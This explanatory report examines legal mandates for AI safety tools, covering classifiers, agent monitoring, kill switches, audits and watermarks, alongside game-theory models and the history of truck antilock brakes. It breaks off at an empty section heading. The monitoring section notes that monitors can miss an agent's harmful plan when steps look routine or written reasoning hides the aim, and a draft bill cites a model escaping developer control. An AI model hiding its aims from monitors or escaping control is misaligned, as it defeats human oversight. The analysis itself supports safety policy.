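# Requiring costly safety tools from frontier AI developers: opposition, phase-in and adoption

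## The safety tools in question and the ways a law can require them

When the AI model Claude Fable 5 launched in 2026, it had a filter that blocked almost every question about biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Blocked questions went to a weaker model, whether they came from students and doctors or from people who wanted a weapon. A law may still require a developer to run such a filter.

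The filter is one of several safety tools, which are technical systems and testing services meant to prevent, detect or stop harm from an AI model. Governments are starting to require such tools from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability. These companies include Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Laws identify them by computing power and money. California's law, for example, targets developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

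These tools cost money, slow down products and make many mistakes. Explaining why developers resist or adopt them, and why governments require or drop them, has to start with what each tool does and what exactly a law can demand, because people use the word "mandate" for duties that vary greatly in strictness.

### Five kinds of tool

A misuse classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests to a model, and often the model's answers, and stops those it flags as dangerous. The developer can then refuse the request or use a fallback, which means sending it to a less capable model. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a dangerous request that it misses. Both terms also apply to actions and to the other tools below.

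Developers can adjust a classifier's threshold to miss fewer dangerous requests or to block fewer harmless ones, but reducing one error increases the other. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones, and calls this a safety margin. Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier, which takes research and time to develop.

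Even a good classifier will flag mostly harmless requests, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, 100 would be dangerous, and the classifier would catch 95 of them. It would also flag about 100,000 harmless requests, more than a thousand for every dangerous one it catches. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how much harm the five missed requests could do.

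The developer pays for the classifier's overhead, which is the extra computing a tool uses as a share of what the model uses without it. If answering a request takes 100 units of computing and checking it takes five more, the overhead is 5%. False positives affect users, who mostly get a weaker answer or none, and are sometimes charged for a blocked request. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, including biology requests, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The harm from false negatives falls on third parties.

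Monitoring is meant for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent leaves a log of its actions and, often, the written reasoning that came before them. A monitor, usually another AI model backed by human reviewers, reads these records and raises an alarm or halts the next step. The developer pays for the computing and the reviewers, and customers wait longer for their results. A false positive freezes a legitimate job halfway through, such as deleting old files at an administrator's request. A false negative misses a harmful plan, perhaps because each step looked routine or the written reasoning did not reveal the aim. Some observers think such misses are becoming more likely. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification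 and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, said of the newest models: "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." That is an advocate's judgement, not a measurement, but it is relevant to any law that relies on monitors.

Shutdown capability is the tested ability to stop a model's training, its service to users and its running agents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, divides it into stopping the model from producing output, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts, and shutting the whole system down. It also lists gentler steps for regulators to consider, such as slowing the model or moving dependent operations to an earlier version. Developers have to build and rehearse all this, but using it costs more, and customers bear much of that cost. The bill therefore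 tells the Department of Homeland Security to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A false positive here is a shutdown triggered by a mistaken alarm, and a false negative is a failure to shut the system down in time or to stop every copy of it.

In an independent evaluation, people from outside the company check its models or its conduct. They may test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, for instance, or audit whether the company did what it promised. Developers pay fees, commit staff time and share secrets, and a slow evaluation can delay a launch. An evaluator may pass a dangerous model, perhaps because the test failed to reveal what the model can do, or raise an alarm over a safe one. A less obvious failure is an audit that correctly finds that a company followed its plan, though the plan was weak.

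One safety tool can also interfere with another. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when outside evaluators tested Fable 5 through the API, the channel by which other software calls the model, it refused flagged prompts. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered those prompts instead, and evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model they had been measuring.

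Marking AI-made content has a different purpose, which is to let people tell synthetic pictures, sound, video or text from those made by humans. The developer builds a hidden pattern into the output (a watermark) or attaches a signed record of its origin. Adding the mark is often cheap, but much of the work falls on the platforms, newsrooms and schools that have to look for it. A false positive can lead a teacher to accuse a pupil of using AI to write an essay that was the pupil's own work. A false negative can occur when somebody takes a screenshot of a fake photograph and the origin record is lost.

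### Four kinds of duty

The least demanding legal requirement is disclosure, which need not oblige a developer to use a safety tool. California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before passage. The final version only requires developers to say whether they used outside evaluators, according to CSIS, so a developer that used none can comply by disclosing that.

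A law can also require a company to follow its own safety framework, the published document in which a developer says which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" such a framework. Because the developer must comply with the framework, if it promises there to use a biology classifier for models above a certain capability, the state can plausibly hold it to that promise, although the statute doesn't mention classifiers.

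How much this binds developers depends on what they write in their frameworks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, surveyed twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include measures against misuse of a deployed model, and nine include conditions for halting a deployment. All twelve also allow for revisions, so a developer that finds a tool too expensive or too clumsy may be able to amend its commitment before breaking it.

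A third approach is to require a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. The clearest AI example is still a private draft, a federal bill circulated by Anthropic. It would let the government ask a judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The test doesn't specify any tool, but a company with a very capable model would struggle to pass it without classifiers and monitors. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a vaguer version from Senate negotiators, which combines a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a general obligation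 to take reasonable precautions. Duties of this kind raise a problem of proof, because somebody has to decide how large a risk is before the harm has happened.

The most specific duty is to install a named tool. The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, whatever else they did about safety. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) found it still in committee in late November. Illinois has already enacted a duty that names a testing service, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state to make large developers retain an independent auditor. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. An inspector can fairly easily check whether a company has the required tool, but a company can comply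 with a tool that works poorly.

Most frontier AI law so far requires developers to disclose information and to have a safety framework of their own. CSIS compared six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a set of international company commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine share four obligations: developers must have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. As CSIS describes them, none of the four names a particular tool or sets an error rate for one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly describes the California and New York laws and parts of the EU's as duties to assess and disclose, and treats the Illinois audit as the departure. A committee of the California Assembly called the state's bill "very light-touch". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation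 In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for a compulsory framework, so the most likely federal duty looks similar.

The EU is a partial exception because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, secure them against attack and mitigate risks. But the Act's wording is broad, and the details are in a code that companies sign voluntarily.

Strict mandates, meaning legal duties to have or use a safety tool or to reach a result that in practice needs one, are therefore rarer than one would think from the headlines. There is a respectable argument for keeping them rare. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the California law, points out that early rules risk entrenching policies that don't work, while late ones leave the public exposed. It favours letting companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their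 own practices and disclose the evidence, while government checks their claims. This helps when a tool errs often, because a developer can replace a bad classifier without waiting for a legislature, but it also lets the developer drop a good one that customers dislike. CSIS is broadly sympathetic to the emerging consensus, but describes the most widely accepted measures in it as the minimum that everyone involved could agree to.

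### Schedules, exceptions and retrofits

Laws seldom impose a costly duty on everyone at once. A phase-in applies the duty in steps, by date, size of firm or share of products. Illinois does this by date. Duties to make disclosures to the state and protect whistleblowers begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An exemption for existing products excludes those that were on the market before the rule. California's transparency report requirement comes close to this, since it applies only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. A waiver excuses a particular company or product from a duty. The EU's Code of Practice has something like this for outside evaluation, which a developer may skip if its model is similar to one already considered safe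 enough or if it cannot find adequate experts.

A retrofit adds a safety tool to a system already in use. For physical products, this tends to be the most expensive way to adopt a tool, because someone has to reach every unit in use. Retrofitting an AI system can cost either less or more than that pattern suggests.

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so it can be changed without access to users' own machines. After the US government issued an export control order on 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and a sister model completely, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). When Anthropic replaced the biology classifier that August, the new version went live on the company's own services on a single date, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow.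 Installation was quick, but rewriting the classifier's rules, retraining it and testing it had taken several weeks, so a deadline for retrofitting a hosted model mainly limits the time available for research.

Released weights are the opposite case. Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall or update the copies, and a user with modest skill can often remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. Any tool that matters therefore has to be in place before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the speed with which models can spread, and so escape their safeguards, as one of three reasons for regulating them. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system through a hosted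 service or something similar, so it apparently would not cover a developer that only published weights for download. However, the bill requires the department to consider how companies make weights available when it revises the definitions each year.

Models also go out of date within months, while a truck may stay on the road for decades. By September 2026, Anthropic was offering Fable 5.1 alongside Fable 5, which was only a few months old. Exempting existing hosted models therefore sacrifices less safety than exempting existing vehicles would, since most of the exempt models will soon have successors that the rule does cover. Released weights, however, can stay in circulation for as long as anyone wants to run them. Rapid turnover also makes long phase-ins hard to design. The Illinois law's first audit duty begins eighteen months after the law was signed. That is a modest lead time for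 setting up an audit profession, but it is long enough for the models legislators had in mind to become obsolete.

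## What theory predicts about requiring a tool before it works well

A government has little reason to require a safety tool that developers would install anyway. Whether a developer would install a tool voluntarily depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

### Why rivals may leave out a tool they both want

Suppose two developers, A and B, sell similar models and can each install the same misuse classifier. Installing it costs a developer 3 units of profit, in computing and in customers who leave after a false positive. The classifier is also worth 2 units to each developer, whoever installs it, because it makes a disaster less likely and a disaster would turn the public against the whole industry. The numbers are invented. Each cell below gives A's gain and then B's, compared with neither having the classifier.

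| | B installs | B does not install |
|---|---|---|
| **A installs** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not install** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each developer is better off if both install the classifier, when each gets 1, than if neither does, when each gets 0. But A does better without it whatever B does, getting 2 instead of 1 if B installs it and 0 instead of −1 if B doesn't. The same is true of B, so neither installs it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mandate that binds both leaves each 1 unit better off, which is one reason a company might lobby for a rule that costs it money.

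Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the frontier AI industry meets most of the conditions in this table. Developers are racing for market share, safety research is expensive up front and benefits rivals who didn't pay for it, and an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would hurt every company's reputation. There is some evidence that safety also loses out to other priorities inside companies. According to Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but the team got 1% to 2%. That fits the table, though a company can break a promise for other reasons.

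The dilemma disappears if customers pay enough for safety. Car makers have had mixed results selling it. Arbel recounts that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge, while Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959 and became famous for it. Rivals who deal with each other for years can also keep an agreement to use the tool by threatening to drop it if the other side does. But this works only if each can see what the other is doing, and a developer can't easily tell whether a competitor has loosened its classifier.

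If each classifier is instead worth only 1 unit to each developer, each loses 1 when both install it, so they will oppose the mandate together. The mandate may still be a good idea, because the table covers only the two companies. Misuse classifiers may well fit this case, since third parties bear most of the harm from harmful requests that the classifier misses. We would therefore expect developers to split over a mandate when the tool mainly protects the industry's reputation, and to oppose it together when the tool mainly protects third parties.

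### Forcing technology that does not exist yet

A technology-forcing rule demands more than existing technology can reliably deliver. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) describe its purpose as making companies bear costs that their products impose on others. The standard example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required 90% cuts in two car pollutants by 1975 and in a third by 1976. No device available when the law passed could achieve these cuts.

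Regulators had previously waited for proof that a device worked before requiring it. This approach, known as technology-following, gives car makers a reason not to perfect a device, since they may then have to fit it to every car. The US government sued the large car makers in 1969 for colluding to hold back emission controls. California and the federal government switched to technology-forcing in 1970 because the older approach had produced poor results, according to a chronology from MIT OpenCourseWare.

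The regulator then has to decide how much to demand, but the companies know more about what is possible. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018) compares the process to a negotiation in which both sides have reasons to distort or conceal information. A company that calls a tool infeasible may win a looser rule or a later date, and it risks little if nobody outside can check. The 1970 Act strengthened this incentive by allowing the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the standards for a year if car makers could not meet them. *Establishing the State of the Art* (Vinsel) adds that the settlement of the collusion case barred the companies from sharing their emissions research, so the agency had very little information when it held its hearings on feasibility.

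Someone who profits from showing that the tool works can break this deadlock. According to Hart, a firm new to supplying the car industry produced the catalytic converter, which cut the cost of compliance far below what car makers had expected. Frontier developers mostly build their own classifiers and monitors, so an AI regulator has fewer outside suppliers to ask. It may have to rely on a developer that already runs the tool and wants its rivals to bear the same cost.

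A deadline also has to be believable. Suppose that developing a tool costs a company 100, and that missing the deadline costs it 300 if the government enforces the rule. The company should invest only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above one in three. That chance depends on its rivals, because a regulator can punish one late company but can hardly close down a whole industry. Enforcement is therefore less likely if every company delays, and more likely if even one is ready on time.

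Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, report Gerard and Lave's argument that car makers took the EPA's deadlines more seriously because the EPA needed an act of Congress to grant long delays, while the agency responsible for car safety could postpone its own rules. Lee and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete because it leaves out how hard the emissions and safety technologies were to develop. Congress still postponed the full emissions cuts until 1980 and 1981 and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. But car makers had introduced catalytic converters by 1975, so a deadline can apparently lead companies to adopt a technology even when they don't meet the deadline itself.

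Requiring a tool before it works well succeeds only if engineers can see a promising route to it. Hart contrasts the scrubbers that remove sulphur from power station smoke with California's 1990 rule on zero-emission vehicles. Power companies had predicted that scrubbers would cause bankruptcies, but they turned out to be cheap. Car makers couldn't build zero-emission vehicles at a reasonable price, so they spent a decade on lobbying and lawsuits, and the state scaled the rule back. Both industries had called the demand unreasonable, but only the car makers were right, so a regulator who hears the same complaint from AI developers learns little from it.

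### Too early to know, too late to change

The sociologist David Collingridge described regulators' difficulty with timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy, and changing it is "expensive, difficult and time-consuming", as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to the groups that form around a technology and gain an interest in keeping it as it is.

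Trout calls frontier AI a classic case of Collingridge's dilemma, but acting late is much harder with released weights than with a hosted model, because nobody can recall released weights. With a hosted model, the resistance comes mainly from customers who have built their work around it.

Some philosophers doubt that regulators face a dilemma, and *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that one can address both sides of the problem. Collingridge himself wanted people to prefer decisions they can correct later. For a safety tool, that suggests requiring it early but making the requirement easy to revise. Whether a poor tool is worth requiring at all depends partly on a calculation.

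### A worked example over three years

Suppose misuse of AI causes an expected loss of 120 a year. A law requires a classifier immediately, and the classifier gets cheaper and better each year. Its cost includes both computing and the annoyance to users.

| Year | Cost of the tool | Share of loss prevented | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 60 | −40 |
| 2 | 70 | 75% | 90 | 20 |
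| 3 | 50 | 90% | 108 | 58 |
| **Total** | **220** | | **258** | **38** |

The mandate gains 38 over three years but loses money in the first year, so an opponent who looked only at that year would have a good case for repeal.

Alternatively, the legislature could wait until year three. If the tool improves only through use, it will still cost 100 and prevent 50% of the loss, so the country will lose 40. If the tool matures anyway, perhaps through laboratory research, it will cost 50 and prevent 90%, and the country will gain 58. Waiting is therefore better by 20 if the tool matures anyway, and worse by 78 if it improves only through use.

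On these numbers, a legislature that intends to act in year three regardless should wait only if it is at least 80% confident that the tool will mature without a mandate. If it can drop the plan in year three when the tool is still poor, about 66% is enough. But if it drops the plan, the tool stays poor, and the loss extends beyond the three years because the country never gets the 58 a year that the tool would eventually have brought.

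Some tools don't improve at all. In that case the mandate loses 40 every year, or 120 in total, and the legislature should not have passed it. The case for acting early depends on the tool improving, and the companies know more than the regulator about whether it will.

A phase-in can reduce the risk. If the law covers only a quarter of AI use in the first year, and engineers learn as much from that quarter as they would from full coverage, the first-year loss falls from 40 to 10. The three-year gain rises to 68, which is more than the gain from either full coverage at once or waiting. Hart also favours phase-ins because they allow time to test a technology in realistic conditions and to adjust the rule if the results disappoint.

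AI safety tools probably improve through both laboratory research and use. In the laboratory, engineers can reduce the computing power a classifier needs, and measurements show that it has fallen. False positives are harder to study there, because ordinary users ask questions that testers don't think of. Anthropic, for instance, rewrote its biology classifier only after launch. Learning through use doesn't always require a mandate, because one developer can run the tool voluntarily and the others can copy what it learns. But that gives each developer a reason to let another go first.

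The size of the expected loss can matter more than any of this. A tool that costs 100 a year and prevents half the expected loss is worth its cost from the first day if that loss is above 200 a year. Nobody can measure the expected loss from a rare catastrophe very precisely, so people who agree about a classifier's cost and effectiveness can still disagree about whether the law should require it.

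### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule can also fail by requiring too little of the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game between a regulator, a "generalist" that builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies, which then bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist builds the model and chooses its safety level, which the specialist can raise before selling the product. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

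In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, *s*. If the generalist brings the model to level *g* and the two companies divide revenue equally, the generalist earns *s*/2 − *g*² and the specialist earns *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)². The squared terms are the companies' costs, so each further step in safety costs more than the previous one. Without regulation, each company adds 1/4, which brings safety to 0.50, and each earns 3/16.

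Now suppose that the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below what the companies were already achieving. The generalist now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 or leave the market. If they divide revenue equally, the generalist does best by spending nothing on safety and leaving all the work to the specialist, whose profit almost vanishes. Final safety falls to 0.49. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate, the generalist does half of the safety work but takes about 88% of the revenue, and safety still ends at 0.49.

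That fall is small, but it can be larger. With equal shares, the formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 pulls safety down to that minimum, which can reduce safety by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum backfires in every game of this form in which both companies get a share of the revenue. They also prove that only weak minimums, meaning those below the unregulated level of safety, can backfire.

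Stronger rules on both companies have the opposite effect. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the final product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 3/16 to 1/4. Without a law, the companies could agree to these levels, but the specialist moves last and would gain by cutting back after the generalist had done its part. Regulation makes the agreement binding. If the two companies split the work equally, the same formulas show that both gain from any final requirement between 0.5 and 1.5, and both lose from a higher one. Above 2, they would abandon the product.

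These results depend heavily on the assumption that buyers pay for safety, which is the source of all the extra profit. If buyers paid nothing for it, neither company would provide any without a rule, so a weak rule could not make things worse and a strong one would cost the companies money. A misuse classifier is closer to this case, since customers mostly notice it when it blocks something harmless. Laufer and colleagues found both effects again in a simulation where buyers also cared about performance, but those buyers still paid for safety.

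The model has a single generalist, so it leaves out the rivalry between frontier developers that the payoff table describes. If there were several generalists, a specialist could leave one that neglected safety. The model also assumes that companies either comply fully or quit, and that the specialist never makes the AI model less safe. In practice, a company can cheat, and someone who adapts an AI model with released weights can remove its safeguards. The model also doesn't include tools improving over time, so it can't show whether to require one early.

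The more robust lesson is that a duty placed only on specialists can backfire. The California law and similar laws don't do this, because they apply to the developers of frontier models. The danger is greater for a legislature that regulates only the uses of AI and sets a low standard to avoid opposition.

### The case against early mandates

Opponents of early mandates have several good arguments, one of which is that a law can lock in a poor tool. If the law names a particular device, companies have to buy it even when something better appears, and its makers gain an interest in keeping the law. Hart finds that rules requiring the "best available" pollution controls have sometimes spread existing technology without encouraging anyone to improve on it. Early truck antilock brakes show the risk of requiring an unreliable device. Arbel thinks that AI is not ready for a named device: "We do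 not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI."

The usual reply is to require a result and let companies choose the method. Lee and colleagues note that this lets companies look for the cheapest solution, including one nobody has invented yet. This approach works well for pollution, which an inspector can measure at the exhaust pipe. It is harder for AI misuse, because the aim is to prevent disasters, and a regulator can't directly measure how many were prevented. The regulator would have to use a substitute, such as the share of test attacks that a classifier stops, and developers might then build classifiers that do well on the test but less well against real misuse.

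Car makers' responses to emissions rules illustrate the objection about box-ticking. Volkswagen built "defeat devices" that detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test lasted. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, used data on car sales from 1998 to 2011 to study a European Union emission standard. Official emission ratings fell by 14%, but car makers achieved this partly by gaming the tests. The standard missed its target, and by his estimate its costs outweighed its benefits. He attributes the companies' choices partly to weak enforcement. Unannounced tests by outsiders would help, but an evaluator who can't see inside an AI company's systems may be easier to fool than someone measuring a car's exhaust.

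Large companies may also gain from a mandate because it hurts small ones more. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% of the revenue of one with $100 million. The large company might support the rule even if it thinks the tool is useless, since it could earn more from customers who leave the small company than it spends on compliance. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Hart reports that many studies find regulation favours larger companies, although it can also attract new companies that sell the means of compliance.

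An obvious answer is to exempt small companies, as California's $500 million revenue threshold does. Thresholds based on computing power alone are less reliable. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the computing power used at today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Exemptions also have a drawback, because a small company's model can be dangerous.

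Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the idea that safety rules hold companies back at all. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. He also applies the payoff table to countries. In his account, each country drops its safety rules to get ahead of the others, but AI capabilities spread so fast that the lead lasts only months, and all of them end up less safe.

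His point about the race between countries is more convincing than his point about innovation. The claim that regulation leaves companies better off goes back to the business scholar Michael Porter. Hart reports that economists have generally not found support for it, though managers often find savings that offset part of the cost. The electric car can also be used to support either side. California's 1990 rule looked like a failure for years, and people who credit environmental standards with today's electric cars are judging those standards over decades, which offers little reassurance to a frontier developer facing a deadline next year.

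### Rewards and insurance

Governments can also make the tool more attractive instead of requiring it. In the payoff table, installing the classifier lowers a developer's payoff by 1, so any subsidy above 1 makes installing it the better choice whatever the rival does. Arbel proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, tax reductions for customers who choose certified systems, and public prizes. He argues that these measures are politically easier than mandates and could produce the knowledge that a good mandate would later need.

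A subsidy requires the government to know what it is paying for. Arbel concedes that safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, and relies on audits to tell them apart. A subsidy also shifts the cost to taxpayers, and it has to be large to change much if the tool drives away paying customers. The prizes would probably appeal most to companies that already take safety seriously.

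Ball proposes offering developers legal protection instead of money. Developers could choose to have a government-authorised private body certify their safety practices. In return, they would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, so a bad standard would not bind every developer. But the offer is only worth taking if developers expect to lose such lawsuits. Certifiers may also be lenient to attract clients, though Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this.

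Insurance relies on the threat of damages too. A company with $10 billion in assets loses the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. An insurer that must cover the rest has good reason to inspect the company and to charge less if the company uses effective tools. The insurer could also revise its conditions whenever a better classifier appeared, without waiting for a legislature. But insured people tend to be less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, and he acknowledges cases in which insurers set prices too low to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

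For frontier AI, Trout recommends a specialised insurer that covers only catastrophic risks and is ideally owned by the developers it insures. He doesn't expect one to appear on its own, so the government would have to require developers to buy the insurance, rather than requiring the tool itself. The insurer would still have to price a kind of disaster that has not yet happened. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research.

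## Four earlier safety devices: truck antilock brakes, airbags, train control and table-saw brakes

Truck antilock brakes are a close American precedent for requiring a safety tool that still fails often. The federal government in effect required them in 1975, a court struck down the requirement three years later, and the government required them again in 1995, after they had become reliable. Car makers fought airbags for about two decades before fitting them to every new car. Railroads finished installing automatic train control five years late. Regulators proposed requiring a brake that stops a table saw's blade when it touches skin, but later withdrew the proposal.

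### Truck antilock brakes: the first attempt

Heavy trucks take longer than cars to stop, and if their wheels lock under hard braking, the trailer can "jackknife", or swing round towards the cab. In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a standard requiring a truck travelling at 60 miles per hour on a dry road to stop within 217 feet without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking any wheel for more than a moment. The rule's history appears in Judge Ely's 1978 opinion in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, which decided the industry's challenge.

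The standard required a result and let manufacturers choose the method. NHTSA denied that it was requiring antilock brakes, but most manufacturers told the agency they couldn't comply without them, and the court agreed. The antilock systems of the time had a small computer on each axle, which sensed when a wheel was about to lock and briefly released the brake.

The standard made trucks depend on this computer. Many trucks needed stronger front brakes to stop in the shorter distance, and stronger brakes lock the wheels more easily. A driver whose front wheels lock can't steer. If the antilock system failed, nothing kept the stronger brakes from locking the wheels, so the truck could be more dangerous than an older one with weaker brakes and no computer.

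Manufacturers also complained about the cost. Ford said the standard had cost it $23 million, and General Motors said $15 million. Bus and truck operators testified that antilock brakes added $1,200 to $1,500 to the cost of each vehicle. The President's Council on Wage and Price Stability estimated capital costs of up to $400 million a year.

NHTSA conceded a longer permitted stopping distance of 245 feet and postponed the start in several steps from January 1972 to early 1975, but it rejected objections about reliability. General Motors warned that a failed system could cause a complete loss of control. The agency answered in 1974 that the main antilock makers had recorded millions of axle miles, with a malfunction rate similar to that of other truck equipment and no accidents caused by the device.

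At the end of 1974, NHTSA also rejected a further delay, which it had itself proposed because the economy was weak. It explained in a letter to Senator Edmund Muskie that the date was very close and that companies had already committed money and jobs to meeting it. Late postponements penalise the companies that prepared on time. Judge Ely sympathised with the agency's reluctance to postpone again after several delays, but thought it should have done so anyway. The standard took effect for trailers in January 1975 and for trucks and buses in March, according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995), the rule that eventually brought antilock brakes back.

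Some trucks met the standard easily, but serious problems began with mass production. One manufacturer had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. Radio interference made some antilock systems fail without warning. Some warning lights stayed off when the system had failed. Others flashed continuously, and drivers or fleet managers sometimes disconnected them. Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses when they arrived.

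The trucking company Consolidated Freightways checked some of its trailers and found that 65% of the antilock devices malfunctioned. A second check, in March 1976, found malfunctions on 48% of trailers, and General Motors' own check found that 59% of systems didn't work. As Judge Ely acknowledged, these checks covered few vehicles, and the companies that ran them had an interest in the result. But manufacturers testified that truck users often didn't report problems, so NHTSA couldn't infer much from a lack of complaints.

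Normal manufacturing variation made the problem worse. General Motors reported that stopping distances could differ by up to 20% between similar trucks. Since every truck had to pass, a manufacturer might have to build its best truck to stop in about 204 feet to keep its worst within 245, which meant fitting more aggressive brakes than NHTSA had intended. The agency accepted this argument and had raised the limit to 293 feet by 1976. It also suspended the standard for buses for a year. Commercial Motor's *Chaos in USA* reported that manufacturers had for a time built vehicles without antilock systems and now didn't know what they should be doing.

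Meanwhile, Paccar, which built Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, and the American Trucking Associations had challenged the standard in court. They argued that nobody had shown a need for it, that it cost too much and that it was beyond current technology. The court rejected the first argument, and cost played little part in its reasoning. It struck down the 60-mile-per-hour stopping distances for trucks and trailers because the standard was "neither reasonable nor practicable at the time it was put into effect".

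The lack of evidence from the road decided the case. More than a year after the standard took effect, NHTSA admitted that it had done no compliance testing. It had tested three of the new tractor-trailers, and otherwise relied on some manufacturers' testimony and the absence of accident reports. The court held that the agency had to make sure its rules didn't make the roads more dangerous. NHTSA would need convincing evidence that antilock brakes were reliable in use before it could require them again.

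The court also objected to the tests. NHTSA had specified how slippery the test road should be, but its measure relied on a tyre that nobody made any more, and the grip of any real surface changed over time. A manufacturer therefore couldn't be sure a truck that passed its own test would pass the government's. NHTSA said it allowed for this by testing on a surface with more grip, but the court ruled that manufacturers were entitled to written criteria. A regulator that sets a maximum error rate for a misuse classifier could face the same objection, since the measured rate depends heavily on which requests the testers choose.

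Levin (1978), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter from NHTSA to a trailer maker, said that the ruling also allowed repair shops to disconnect working antilock systems on trucks already on the road. NHTSA still disagreed that such systems could make the roads less safe. American manufacturers stopped developing them for heavy vehicles. One supplier, A-C Sparkplug, made about 180,000 units a year before the ruling and about 500 in 1984. Apparently few truck buyers wanted the device without the mandate, and the companies that had invested in it lost their market.

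### Truck antilock brakes: the second attempt

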